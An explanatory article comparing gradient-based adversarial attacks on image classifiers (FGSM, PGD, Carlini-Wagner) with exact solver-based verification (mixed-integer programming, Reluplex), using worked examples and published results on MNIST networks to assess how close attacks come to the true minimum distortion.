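# Exact optimisation-based attacks and gradient attacks on image classifiers: how they compare and what the comparison shows

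## What gradient attacks and exact attacks compute

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a misclassified input that is close to a correctly classified image. The change can be too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports the best-known case, in which GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier of the time, labelled a panda photograph a gibbon after its pixel values were shifted by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

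Gradient attacks and exact attacks both search for adversarial examples and, in the forms described here, need full access to the network's weights. A gradient attack follows the derivatives of a loss with respect to the pixels, much as training follows the derivatives with respect to the weights, and returns whatever image it has reached when it stops. An exact attack writes the whole network as a set of constraints and passes them to a solver. If the solver runs to completion, it returns the nearest adversarial example or proves that none lies within the allowed distance. Gradient attacks run on very large networks, but exact attacks usually finish only on small ones, so most of what researchers have learned by comparing them comes from classifiers for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

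### Distances, and the two questions an attack can answer

"Close" needs a measure. Write x for the original image, x′ for the changed one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Four measures are in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
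- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

The four distances can differ greatly for the same perturbation. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all four. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L1 distance of 78.4, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. A claim about robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the norm. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. They acknowledge that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

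The margin, f(x′), is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The classifier misclassifies x′ when the margin is negative. An attack can address either of two problems. The fixed-budget problem is to determine whether any valid image within distance ε of x in the chosen norm has a negative margin, where ε is the perturbation budget. The minimum-norm problem is to find the minimum distortion, which is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient attacks, groups them by which problem they address.

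An exact solver for either the minimum-norm or the fixed-budget problem can also solve the other. The minimum distortion determines the answer for every budget, and a fixed-budget solver can find the minimum distortion by binary search over ε. Over a whole test set, the fixed-budget problem gives an adversarial error (the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, either unperturbed or after some allowed perturbation), and the minimum-norm problem gives an average distance. A targeted attack must reach one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can reach any wrong class. The nearest untargeted example is the closest of the targeted ones across all wrong classes.

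### How gradient attacks search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the training loss, typically the cross-entropy, which rises as the predicted probability of the true label y falls, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

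FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it treats the network as if it were linear around the image. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the change that raises it most within an L-infinity budget of ε moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε, so changes too small to see can together change the classifier's answer.

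For logistic regression the assumption holds, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and no other attack within that budget could have raised it further. This guarantee does not hold for networks with hidden layers. At the same budget, a maxout network (a deeper, nonlinear model) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images. This result does not show how many of the other 10.6% the network would have misclassified under a better-chosen perturbation.

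Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x′, y)))

where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. For L-infinity the projection is just clipping: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 1 goes back into range. The attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM would shoot straight ahead.

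PGD still climbs to a local maximum of the loss, which depends on where it starts. The usual remedy is to start from a point drawn uniformly at random from the allowed region around x (a random start) and to repeat the attack from other such points (restarts). The image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart, but the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much larger loss might exist that gradient methods rarely find. An exact attack can settle whether they exist, while more restarts cannot, since every restart uses the same kind of search.

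*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as further weaknesses of PGD. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the true class to nearly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 defence, an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of test images correctly classified. The same attack left only 41.16% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores and targeted nine classes in turn.

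AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third is a minimum-norm gradient attack called FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the defenders had reported for 48 of 49 published defences without a random component, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

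Carlini and Wagner's attack addresses the minimum-norm problem. The requirement that the classifier output a target class t is awkward for gradient descent, because an answer either is t or is not, and there is no slope in between. So they turn it into a penalty and minimise

D(x, x + δ) + c · g(x + δ)

where D is the distance and g is a loss on the raw scores (the logits): the highest score among the classes other than t, minus the score of t, cut off at zero. The penalty vanishes once the classifier prefers t, and from there on only the distance counts. In an untargeted version g is the margin itself, cut off at zero.

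The constant c sets how heavily misclassification counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image stays correctly classified. If it is too large, the first steps reduce the misclassification term with little effect from the distance term, and the attack ends further from x than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In the experiments they used to choose their design, they ran 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. A change of variables keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. Their L2 attack also starts from several random points in a ball around x, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

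Among the seven losses they tried, the best gave distances about three times smaller than the worst, cross-entropy. They also report that the smallest c for which the attack succeeded gave a distance within 5% of optimal 70% of the time. "Optimal" here means the best result of the same attack at any value of c, so this figure is not evidence about the true minimum distortion.

FGSM and Carlini-Wagner remain in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) presents FGSM as the fast attack and Carlini-Wagner as the stronger but slower one. It is still uncertain whether such attacks find the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that minimum-norm attacks don't come with a measure of their effectiveness, and that two of them, or one under two configurations, may return different distances for the same image. For large networks, the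 best available benchmark is the smallest distance found by any attack in a pool, which falls whenever someone adds a better attack.

### How an exact attack works

Exact attacks rely on the structure of networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), as most classifiers in this literature do. A ReLU passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Nearly everything else in the network (fully connected layers, convolutions, batch normalisation at test time) is linear. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the whole network becomes one linear function, valid on the region of images that produce that pattern. Minimising a linear function over such a region is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, so the difficulty lies in choosing the pattern.

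A mixed-integer program (MIP) hands that choice to the solver by giving ReLUs variables that must equal 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, set out the encoding as follows. Take one unit with input z and output y = max(z, 0), and suppose that z stays between l and u for every image within the budget. If u ≤ 0 the unit is always off and y = 0. If l ≥ 0 it is always on and y = z. Neither case needs a 0-1 variable. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable, and the program gets a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

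y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth holds automatically because z is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to the known bound y ≤ u. The four inequalities therefore admit exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

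The bounds l and u come from propagating the allowed range of pixel values through the network layer by layer. Tighter bounds leave fewer unstable units, which makes the problem easier to solve. An L-infinity budget adds only linear constraints, −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε for each pixel. The solver can minimise the margin within the budget, or minimise the distance subject to misclassification. Tjeng and colleagues note that L1, L2 and L-infinity distances need no further 0-1 variables. An L0 distance does need them, because it counts the changed pixels.

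The solver uses branch and bound, for example to minimise the margin. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes branch and bound as a way to find a global minimum and confirm that it is global, which gradient descent cannot do.

The solver first relaxes the problem to a linear program by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. For each unstable unit, the pair (z, y) may then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whereas the true ReLU allows only the two edges that meet at (0, 0). The relaxed problem includes every real possibility plus some that no image can produce, so its minimum is a proven lower bound on the true minimum. If this bound is above zero, the solver has certified that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

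The solver also keeps the best solution so far, which is the lowest margin it has found on an actual image. The image can come from any source, including a gradient attack, as long as it is allowed. The true minimum lies between the proven bound and the best solution, and the difference between them is the optimality gap.

To close the gap, the solver branches by picking an unstable unit and splitting the problem into one copy with the unit off and one with it on. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the same step in a later family of verifiers, where a split adds the constraint z ≥ 0 or z < 0 and a linear program can then bound each half. The new bounds are at least as tight as before, because the split removes one unit's triangle relaxation. The solver discards a half if its proven bound is above the best solution so far, and otherwise may split it again. The search ends when the gap falls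 below a small tolerance. For the fixed-budget problem, it can end sooner, once some image has a negative margin or every remaining piece has a positive bound.

Solvers differ in which unit they split and how they compute their bounds. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet, two earlier tools from automated logic, fit the same scheme. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues developed a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split and applied it to convolutional networks on which previous methods often failed. They still described all such methods as far from scaling to realistic networks.

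### Bounds from above and from below

An adversarial example at distance 0.2 proves that the minimum distortion is at most 0.2, but there may be another at 0.05. A certificate for ε = 0.1 proves that the minimum distortion is more than 0.1, but not how much more. Carlini and Wagner described these two ways of evaluating robustness, attacks that show an upper bound and proofs that give a lower bound, and warned that an upper bound from a weak attack may be useless.

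An exact attack brings the upper and lower limits on the smallest adversarial distortion together. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) do this by bisection in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They start with the distortion of an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack as the upper limit and zero as the lower, then repeatedly query a solver at a distance between them until the limits are within 0.001 of each other.

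If the solver times out before its bounds meet, an exact attack returns an interval for the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The upper end is the distance to the closest example found, and the lower end is the largest distance proven safe. A gradient attack gives only the upper end. If it finds no adversarial example within a given perturbation budget, one may still exist.

### A network with one ReLU

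A classifier with a single input number and a single ReLU is enough to show the two methods coming apart. Let its margin be

f(x) = 0.5 − 0.2x − 2 ReLU(−x − 0.5)

and let the "image" be x = 0, where the margin is 0.5 and the classifier is right. The budget is ε = 1, so the attack may move x anywhere between −1 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, x has no other limits.

The ReLU is off when x > −0.5, and f(x) = 0.5 − 0.2x falls slowly as x increases. The ReLU is on when x < −0.5, and f(x) = 1.5 + 1.8x falls steeply as x decreases. The margin peaks at 0.6 when x = −0.5, and the starting image is to the right of that peak.

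FGSM computes the slope at 0, where the margin falls to the right, and jumps to x = 1. The margin there is 0.3, so the attack fails. PGD started at 0 follows the same slope in smaller steps, reaches 1, and stays there, so extra steps do not help.

A random start can help. If PGD starts below −0.5, it moves left to −1, where f = −0.3, and succeeds. If it starts above −0.5, it moves right and fails. A uniform draw from −1 to 1 lands below −0.5 with probability 25%, so a single run fails 75% of the time, and ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%. This example has only one input, however. If ten separate pixels each had to start in the correct quarter of their range, each run would have about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Trained networks need not be this hard for PGD, and the clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues saw are a reason to hope that they seldom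 are.

Suppose the solver has only crude bounds for the ReLU's input, l = −1.5 and u = 1.5. The relaxation returns a margin of −1.3 at x = −1, because the triangle lets the ReLU output 1 there when its true output is 0.5. The actual network's margin at x = −1 is −0.3, so the solver now has a real adversarial example, a proven lower bound of −1.3 on the margin, and a gap of 1 between the two margins.

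To find the true minimum it branches. With the ReLU off, x must be at least −0.5 and the lowest margin is 0.3, at x = 1. This is the very point where FGSM and PGD got stuck, and the solver discards the branch, since 0.3 is above −0.3. With the ReLU on, x is at most −0.5 and the lowest margin is −0.3, at x = −1. The gap is zero. (The ReLU's input really ranges only from −1.5 to 0.5, and with those bounds the first relaxation would have returned −0.3 with no branching at all.)

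For the minimum distortion, the solver can repeat the fixed-budget problem at other values of ε:

| Budget ε | Lowest margin, ReLU off | Lowest margin, ReLU on | Result | Minimum distortion lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | example | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | never on | certificate | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 | certificate | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.325 | −0.075 | example | 0.75 and 0.875 |
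| 0.8125 | 0.3375 | 0.0375 | certificate | 0.8125 and 0.875 |

The limits converge to 0.833, because 1.5 + 1.8x reaches zero at x = −0.833. The solver could also minimise the distance directly. The nearest boundary point is 0.833 away with the ReLU on and 2.5 away with it off, so the minimum distance is 0.833.

Gradient descent from 0 with no budget moves right and first crosses the boundary at 2.5, three times as far away as the nearest boundary point. The Carlini-Wagner objective gives the same result. With squared distance as the first term, descent from 0 settles at x = c/10, so the search over c ends at 25 and returns 2.5. Already at c = 2, the objective is lower at the near boundary point (0.69) than where descent settles (0.96, at x = 0.2), but the peak at −0.5 lies between them. The attack's random starting points would give it a way past the peak, because 40% of points drawn from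 within 2.5 of the image fall on the steep side.

### Why exact answers are expensive

One ReLU has two states, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex* that a solver that enumerates the cases may have to check every pattern. Their tool, also called Reluplex, extends a standard algorithm for linear programs to ReLU constraints. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated attempts to repair a violated constraint have failed. It proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so the solver must have skipped nearly all of them.

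No known method avoids the explosion in every case, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that none will. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it probably has no fast general algorithm. They constructed a network that evaluates a logical formula, so finding a suitable input means finding values that make the formula true.

The proof was flawed. Its construction requires inputs that behave like the logical values 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a small ReLU circuit meant to admit only numbers near 0 or 1. But the circuit also admits 0.5, because both of its ReLUs are then off and its output is 0, which is within the permitted range.

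*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired both this half of the proof and the other half, which must show that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The original proof used the input itself as the certificate without showing that it could be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLUs are on and off, since a linear program can find a suitable input once that pattern is known. The problem is therefore tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

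These results concern general constraints on inputs and outputs. For adversarial examples specifically, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has one within a given L-infinity distance of an image is NP-complete, and that the same holds for the other norms. Proving that there is none is coNP-complete. In practice, anybody can check an adversarial example by running it through the network once, but nobody knows of a short proof of robustness that would work for every network. A gradient attack can succeed without searching every image within that distance, whereas a certificate has to account for all of them.

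All of this describes the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they did not consider how likely training is to produce similar networks. For a trained classifier, the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to solving time. Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time correlates much more closely with the number of unstable ReLUs, which is why they could handle a network with more than 100,000 units. Size was still a hard limit with the tools of 2017. Carlini and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units so that they could use Reluplex to find provably nearest adversarial examples for MNIST digits.

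## Carlini-Wagner against Reluplex on a small MNIST network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of how close a gradient attack comes to the true minimum distortion. They attacked MNIST digits with Carlini-Wagner, then used Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples. In most groups of runs that finished, the nearest adversarial example was on average 6% to 12% closer to the original image than the one the attack found, and in some individual cases it was more than 40% closer. The paper was first released as *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* and later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*.

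### The solver and the search

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, not a MIP solver. An SMT solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of constraints, which here are linear inequalities and statements of the form y = max(z, 0). Reluplex stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, so the two can mismatch. It tries to repair mismatches before it resorts to splitting, but repairing one can cause another. In Katz and colleagues' tests, the limit was five repairs per unit. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest.

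In principle Reluplex is as exact as a MIP solver, and Tjeng and colleagues class both as "complete" verifiers, their term for exact ones. But Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee. Tjeng and colleagues' MIP solver found minimum distortions for MNIST digits two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though they took the Reluplex times from another group's experiments.

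Reluplex is slow, so Carlini and colleagues had to use a very small network. It was fully connected, with 24 units in each layer and about 20,000 weights, nearly all of them between the pixels and the first layer. It still classified 97% of digits correctly. They also trained a second version using the adversarial training defence of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a network on images that PGD has perturbed.

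The comparison uses ten arbitrarily chosen test images, each attacked towards each of the nine wrong labels, which makes 90 cases for each combination of network and norm (L-infinity or L1). Because the attacks are targeted, the averages below overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example of any label.

The binary search for the minimum distortion begins halfway between zero and the Carlini-Wagner distance. If the true minimum is 12% below that distance, the solver must prove that no adversarial example exists within 50%, then 75%, then 87.5% of it before the fourth query, at 93.75%, finds a closer one. Reaching the search's tolerance of 0.001 takes six queries from a starting L-infinity distance of 0.042, which is typical for the standard network, and thirteen from an L1 distance of 7.55.

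The L1 runs had a further handicap. Reluplex as released could measure only L-infinity distances, so Carlini and colleagues wrote the absolute change d in each pixel as

|d| = ReLU(2d) − d

This encoding is correct, but it adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that has fewer than 100. Tjeng and colleagues avoid this by giving each pixel a variable t with t ≥ d and t ≥ −d and using the sum of the t's. These constraints are linear inequalities, which Reluplex can also handle. The shortage of finished L1 runs is probably due in part to the encoding and is weak evidence about the difficulty of the L1 norm itself.

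### How far the attack stopped short

The full results follow. "Closest known" is the upper limit when the search ended. For a finished run, this is within 0.001 of the minimum distortion.

| Network | Norm | Runs counted | Carlini-Wagner distance | Closest known distance | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | L-infinity | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
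| Standard | L1 | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Standard | L1 | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from the six L1 runs on the standard network because there were too few. The improvements appear to be percentages of the Carlini-Wagner distance. They are slightly larger as percentages of the true minimum, and the retitled version of the paper gives them as 6.6% to 13%.

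The rows for all 90 runs understate the gap. When Reluplex timed out, Carlini and colleagues recorded the smallest upper limit it had reached, which was the Carlini-Wagner distance if the solver had not yet found anything closer. Such a run counts as a 0% improvement even if a much closer example exists. One can calculate from the table that the 52 unfinished L-infinity runs on the standard network had an average recorded improvement of 1.9%, against 11.6% for the finished ones. For the 26 unfinished L1 runs on the adversarially trained network, the average was less than 0.1%. Such low figures are expected with binary search, because a run has to complete several proofs before it can register a modest improvement. The 6.0% for the standard network is therefore a lower bound on the average gap.

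The finished runs are also a biased sample, because Reluplex tended to finish when adversarial examples were close to the original image. On the standard network, the L-infinity runs that finished started from an average distance of 0.042, while those that timed out started from about 0.078. These data therefore can't show whether Carlini-Wagner does better or worse when adversarial examples are farther away.

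The 34.9% looks odd beside its own row, since going from 1.94 to 1.731 is a reduction of only 10.8%. The two figures weight the cases differently. The mean improvement averages the percentages, so every case counts equally, whereas cases with large distances dominate the ratio of the mean distances. As an invented example, suppose the distance fell from 0.3 to 0.11 in three of the six cases and from 3.58 to 3.352 in the other three. The mean distances would be exactly 1.94 and 1.731, but the improvements would be 63% and 6%, with a mean of 34.9%. The same effect appears less strongly elsewhere in the table. For the 64 finished L1 runs, the mean improvement is 6.3%, but the mean distance fell by only 1.2%.

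A large percentage gap can come from an image that was already very close to the boundary, where the attack missed by a small absolute amount. In the finished L-infinity runs on the standard network, the average miss was 0.004, about one grey level out of 255. The search tolerance of 0.001 matters at this scale, since it is 2.6% of the average minimum. The search reports the upper limit, so the true gap may be larger by up to 0.001.

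### A second measurement with the same tools

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared Carlini-Wagner with Reluplex on 100 correctly classified MNIST images. They were testing fast ways to compute robustness certificates and used the exact distances from Reluplex as a reference. The networks were again very small, with two or three layers of 20 units. The target label was the network's second choice, a random wrong label, or the label the network considered least likely. All distances are L-infinity averages, and the gap is the difference between the Carlini-Wagner and Reluplex averages as a share of the Carlini-Wagner average.

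| Layers | Target label | Carlini-Wagner | Exact | Gap | Reluplex time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | runner-up | 0.0438 | 0.0415 | 5.5% | 134 seconds |
| 2 | random | 0.0806 | 0.0777 | 3.7% | 38 seconds |
| 2 | least likely | 0.1224 | 0.1171 | 4.3% | 6 minutes |
| 3 | runner-up | 0.0479 | 0.0423 | 11.5% | 4.7 hours |
| 3 | random | 0.0811 | 0.0682 | 15.9% | 11.6 hours |
| 3 | least likely | 0.1121 | 0.1045 | 6.8% | 12.6 hours |

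These gaps are of the same order as those Carlini and colleagues found, and they come from ten times as many images. But the gap is wider in the three-layer network for every kind of target, and about four times as wide for random targets. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but they give reason to be wary of assuming that an attack which is near-optimal on a toy network stays near-optimal on a bigger one. The extra layer of 20 units multiplied the solving time by between 126 and about 1,100, so it was impractical to test much larger networks with Reluplex.

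The exact distances can also be used to judge certificates. For random targets in the two-layer network, the true minimum distance averaged 0.0777. Weng and colleagues' fast method certified an average of 0.0309, which is 60% too low, while Carlini-Wagner found an average of 0.0806, which is 4% too high. On these networks, the attack gave a much better estimate of the true minimum than the fast certificate did, although only the certificate is a guaranteed lower bound.

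An attack that is near-optimal on average is not guaranteed to be near-optimal on every network. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the minimum L1 distortion to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of units. This result covers any gradient attack with a reasonable limit on its steps. If such attacks do well on trained classifiers, it is because training tends to produce networks that are easier for them than the worst case.

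### Where the attack went wrong

Carlini and colleagues report that in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack had found. They attribute this to gradient descent finding a local minimum, which they could test because Reluplex had found the nearest example. They moved the starting point a small step from the original image towards that example and ran gradient descent again. It then reached the nearest example much more often. A small step in a random direction helped little.

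So the attack could descend to the nearest example if it started on the right slope. Random steps were probably ineffective because a random direction in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. The typical cosine between them is about 1/28, so a small random step makes almost no progress towards the nearest example. The one-ReLU network had the same problem, with the slope at the image pointing away from the nearer boundary, but there a random start had a 25% chance of landing on the right side.

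The failures also clustered by image. If the attack's example was much farther away than the nearest one for one target label, the attack tended to miss the nearest example for many of that image's other target labels too. On the adversarially trained network, the nearest L-infinity examples for one image of a 9 were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had at first led away from the nearest example for most of the targets. The absolute distances in these cases were not always large, so searching for images with large distances would not have reliably identified them.

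If the nine targets of an image succeed or fail together, the 90 cases from ten images carry little more information than a sample of ten.

### What the exact distances say about a defence

Defenders usually test a defence by attacking it, but this does not show whether the network has become more robust or only harder to attack by gradient descent. Adversarial training may have only the second effect, since it trains a network specifically against PGD, a gradient attack. If it only made the network's gradients misleading to attacks, the distance found by Carlini-Wagner would increase but the true minimum distance would not.

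Carlini and colleagues compared the two networks on the 35 L-infinity cases in which Reluplex had finished for both.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner distance | Minimum distortion | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

Adversarial training raised the average minimum distortion by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165. The paper calls this an improvement "by an average of 423%", but 0.165 is 423% of 0.039, so the increase is 323%. The gap between the attack and the exact answer barely changed, so there is no sign that the defence worked by misleading the attack. Carlini and colleagues believed this was the first proof that a defence not designed to be provable had increased robustness.

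The proof covers 35 cases on one pair of networks, and the 4.2-fold increase in distance probably overstates the defence's effect. The 35 include only cases that finished on the standard network, which were mostly those with nearby adversarial examples, where there was the most room for improvement. Over all 90 cases, the average closest known distance rose by a factor of 3.3, from 0.061 to 0.203, but many of those distances are only upper limits. Carlini-Wagner alone would have given factors of 4.3 on the 35 cases and 3.5 on all 90, so the solver confirmed the average effect that the gradient attack had already indicated.

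In 7 of the 35 cases, the minimum distortion was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. Each case concerns one target label, so the images themselves did not necessarily become easier to attack, because the nearest adversarial example might have had a different label. Still, an average over all the cases can hide those where the distortion fell, and Carlini and colleagues took this result as a reason to evaluate defences on many more images than they had.

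The adversarially trained network was also much easier to analyse. Reluplex finished 81 of 90 L-infinity cases on it against 38 on the standard network, and 64 L1 cases against 6. This surprised Carlini and colleagues, because the searches began from larger distances and should have taken longer. They wondered whether the network relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. To check, they counted the units that switched on or off between each original image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks.

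That may have been the wrong thing to count, because a unit that does not switch at one adversarial example may still be able to switch elsewhere within the budget, and the solver then has to account for it. Tjeng and colleagues later counted the ReLUs they could prove stable over the whole budget. They found many in every robustly trained network they examined, and argued that the need to resist perturbations produces them. This is consistent with the 2017 result, though nobody has shown that it explains it.

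### Are gradient attacks "universal"?

Based on their conjecture about PGD, Mądry and colleagues called it a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, which use only gradients. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand the others too. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. As part of their evidence, they attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. It kept 89.3% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, and 94.0% against a single 40-step run using the Carlini-Wagner loss.

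Their own figures show that the starting point still mattered. A single 100-step run of PGD left accuracy at 91.8%, so the other 19 restarts caused errors on another 2.5% of the test images. Even if the final losses cluster tightly, a small difference in loss can decide whether the margin drops below zero.

Carlini and colleagues went further than their data allow when they took their near-optimal averages as support for universality. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture compares PGD with other gradient attacks, but Reluplex is not a gradient attack, so its results cannot test the conjecture. Relying on a gradient attack requires a stronger claim, that no adversarial example lies much closer than the one the attack finds. The averages support this claim, but the gaps of 30% to 47% contradict it for particular images. The claim also fails for first-order attacks as a class, because they include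 FGSM, which Carlini and colleagues note does substantially worse than the iterative attacks.

Ten images are very few for a claim about universality. If gradient descent failed badly on 10% of all MNIST digits, a random sample of ten would include none of those digits 35% of the time. A larger repetition with several gradient attacks has since given the claim stronger support.

The size of the network is harder to correct for. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues defended had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a further layer of 1,024 units. When they trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD at a budget of 0.3, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training on the same architecture worked. A network with 24 units per layer may therefore differ from a larger one in more than the number of local minima, and the results of Carlini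 and colleagues do not show whether the gap would grow or shrink on a larger network.

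## PGD against a mixed-integer solver on whole test sets

Carlini and colleagues showed that a gradient attack can miss nearby adversarial examples, but they tested too few images, only ten, to measure how often this happens. Tjeng and colleagues counted the misses within a fixed L-infinity budget over all 10,000 MNIST test images, which was feasible because their MIP solver, MIPVerify, needed only seconds per image on some networks. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1, PGD found an adversarial error of 4.11% and the solver found 4.38%, a difference of 27 images. On a network of the same size, trained and attacked at a budget of 0.4, PGD found 39.22% and the solver 48.98%, a difference of 976 images. For every image in both cases, the solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed within the budget, so its figures are exact.

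### How the solver became fast enough

The solver has to solve a separate problem for each of the 10,000 images in the test set. In Weng and colleagues' runs, Reluplex averaged up to 12.6 hours per image on networks with at most 60 hidden units, though it was searching for the minimum distortion. MIPVerify averaged 3.52 seconds per image on the network with 4,804 ReLUs at a budget of 0.1, or about ten hours for the whole test set on a machine with eight processors. The speedup comes mostly from tighter bounds l and u on the input of each ReLU, which leave fewer unstable units and smaller triangle relaxations.

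The solver computes the bounds only for images within the budget. With ε = 0.1, a pixel can vary by at most 0.2, or by 0.1 if it starts fully black or fully white, as most MNIST pixels do. Over all valid images, it can vary by 1. The input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so its range is five to ten times narrower within the budget, and many more units are always on or always off. An earlier MIP tool by Fischetti and Jo did not restrict the bounds this way, so Tjeng and colleagues expected their solver to be at least ten times faster.

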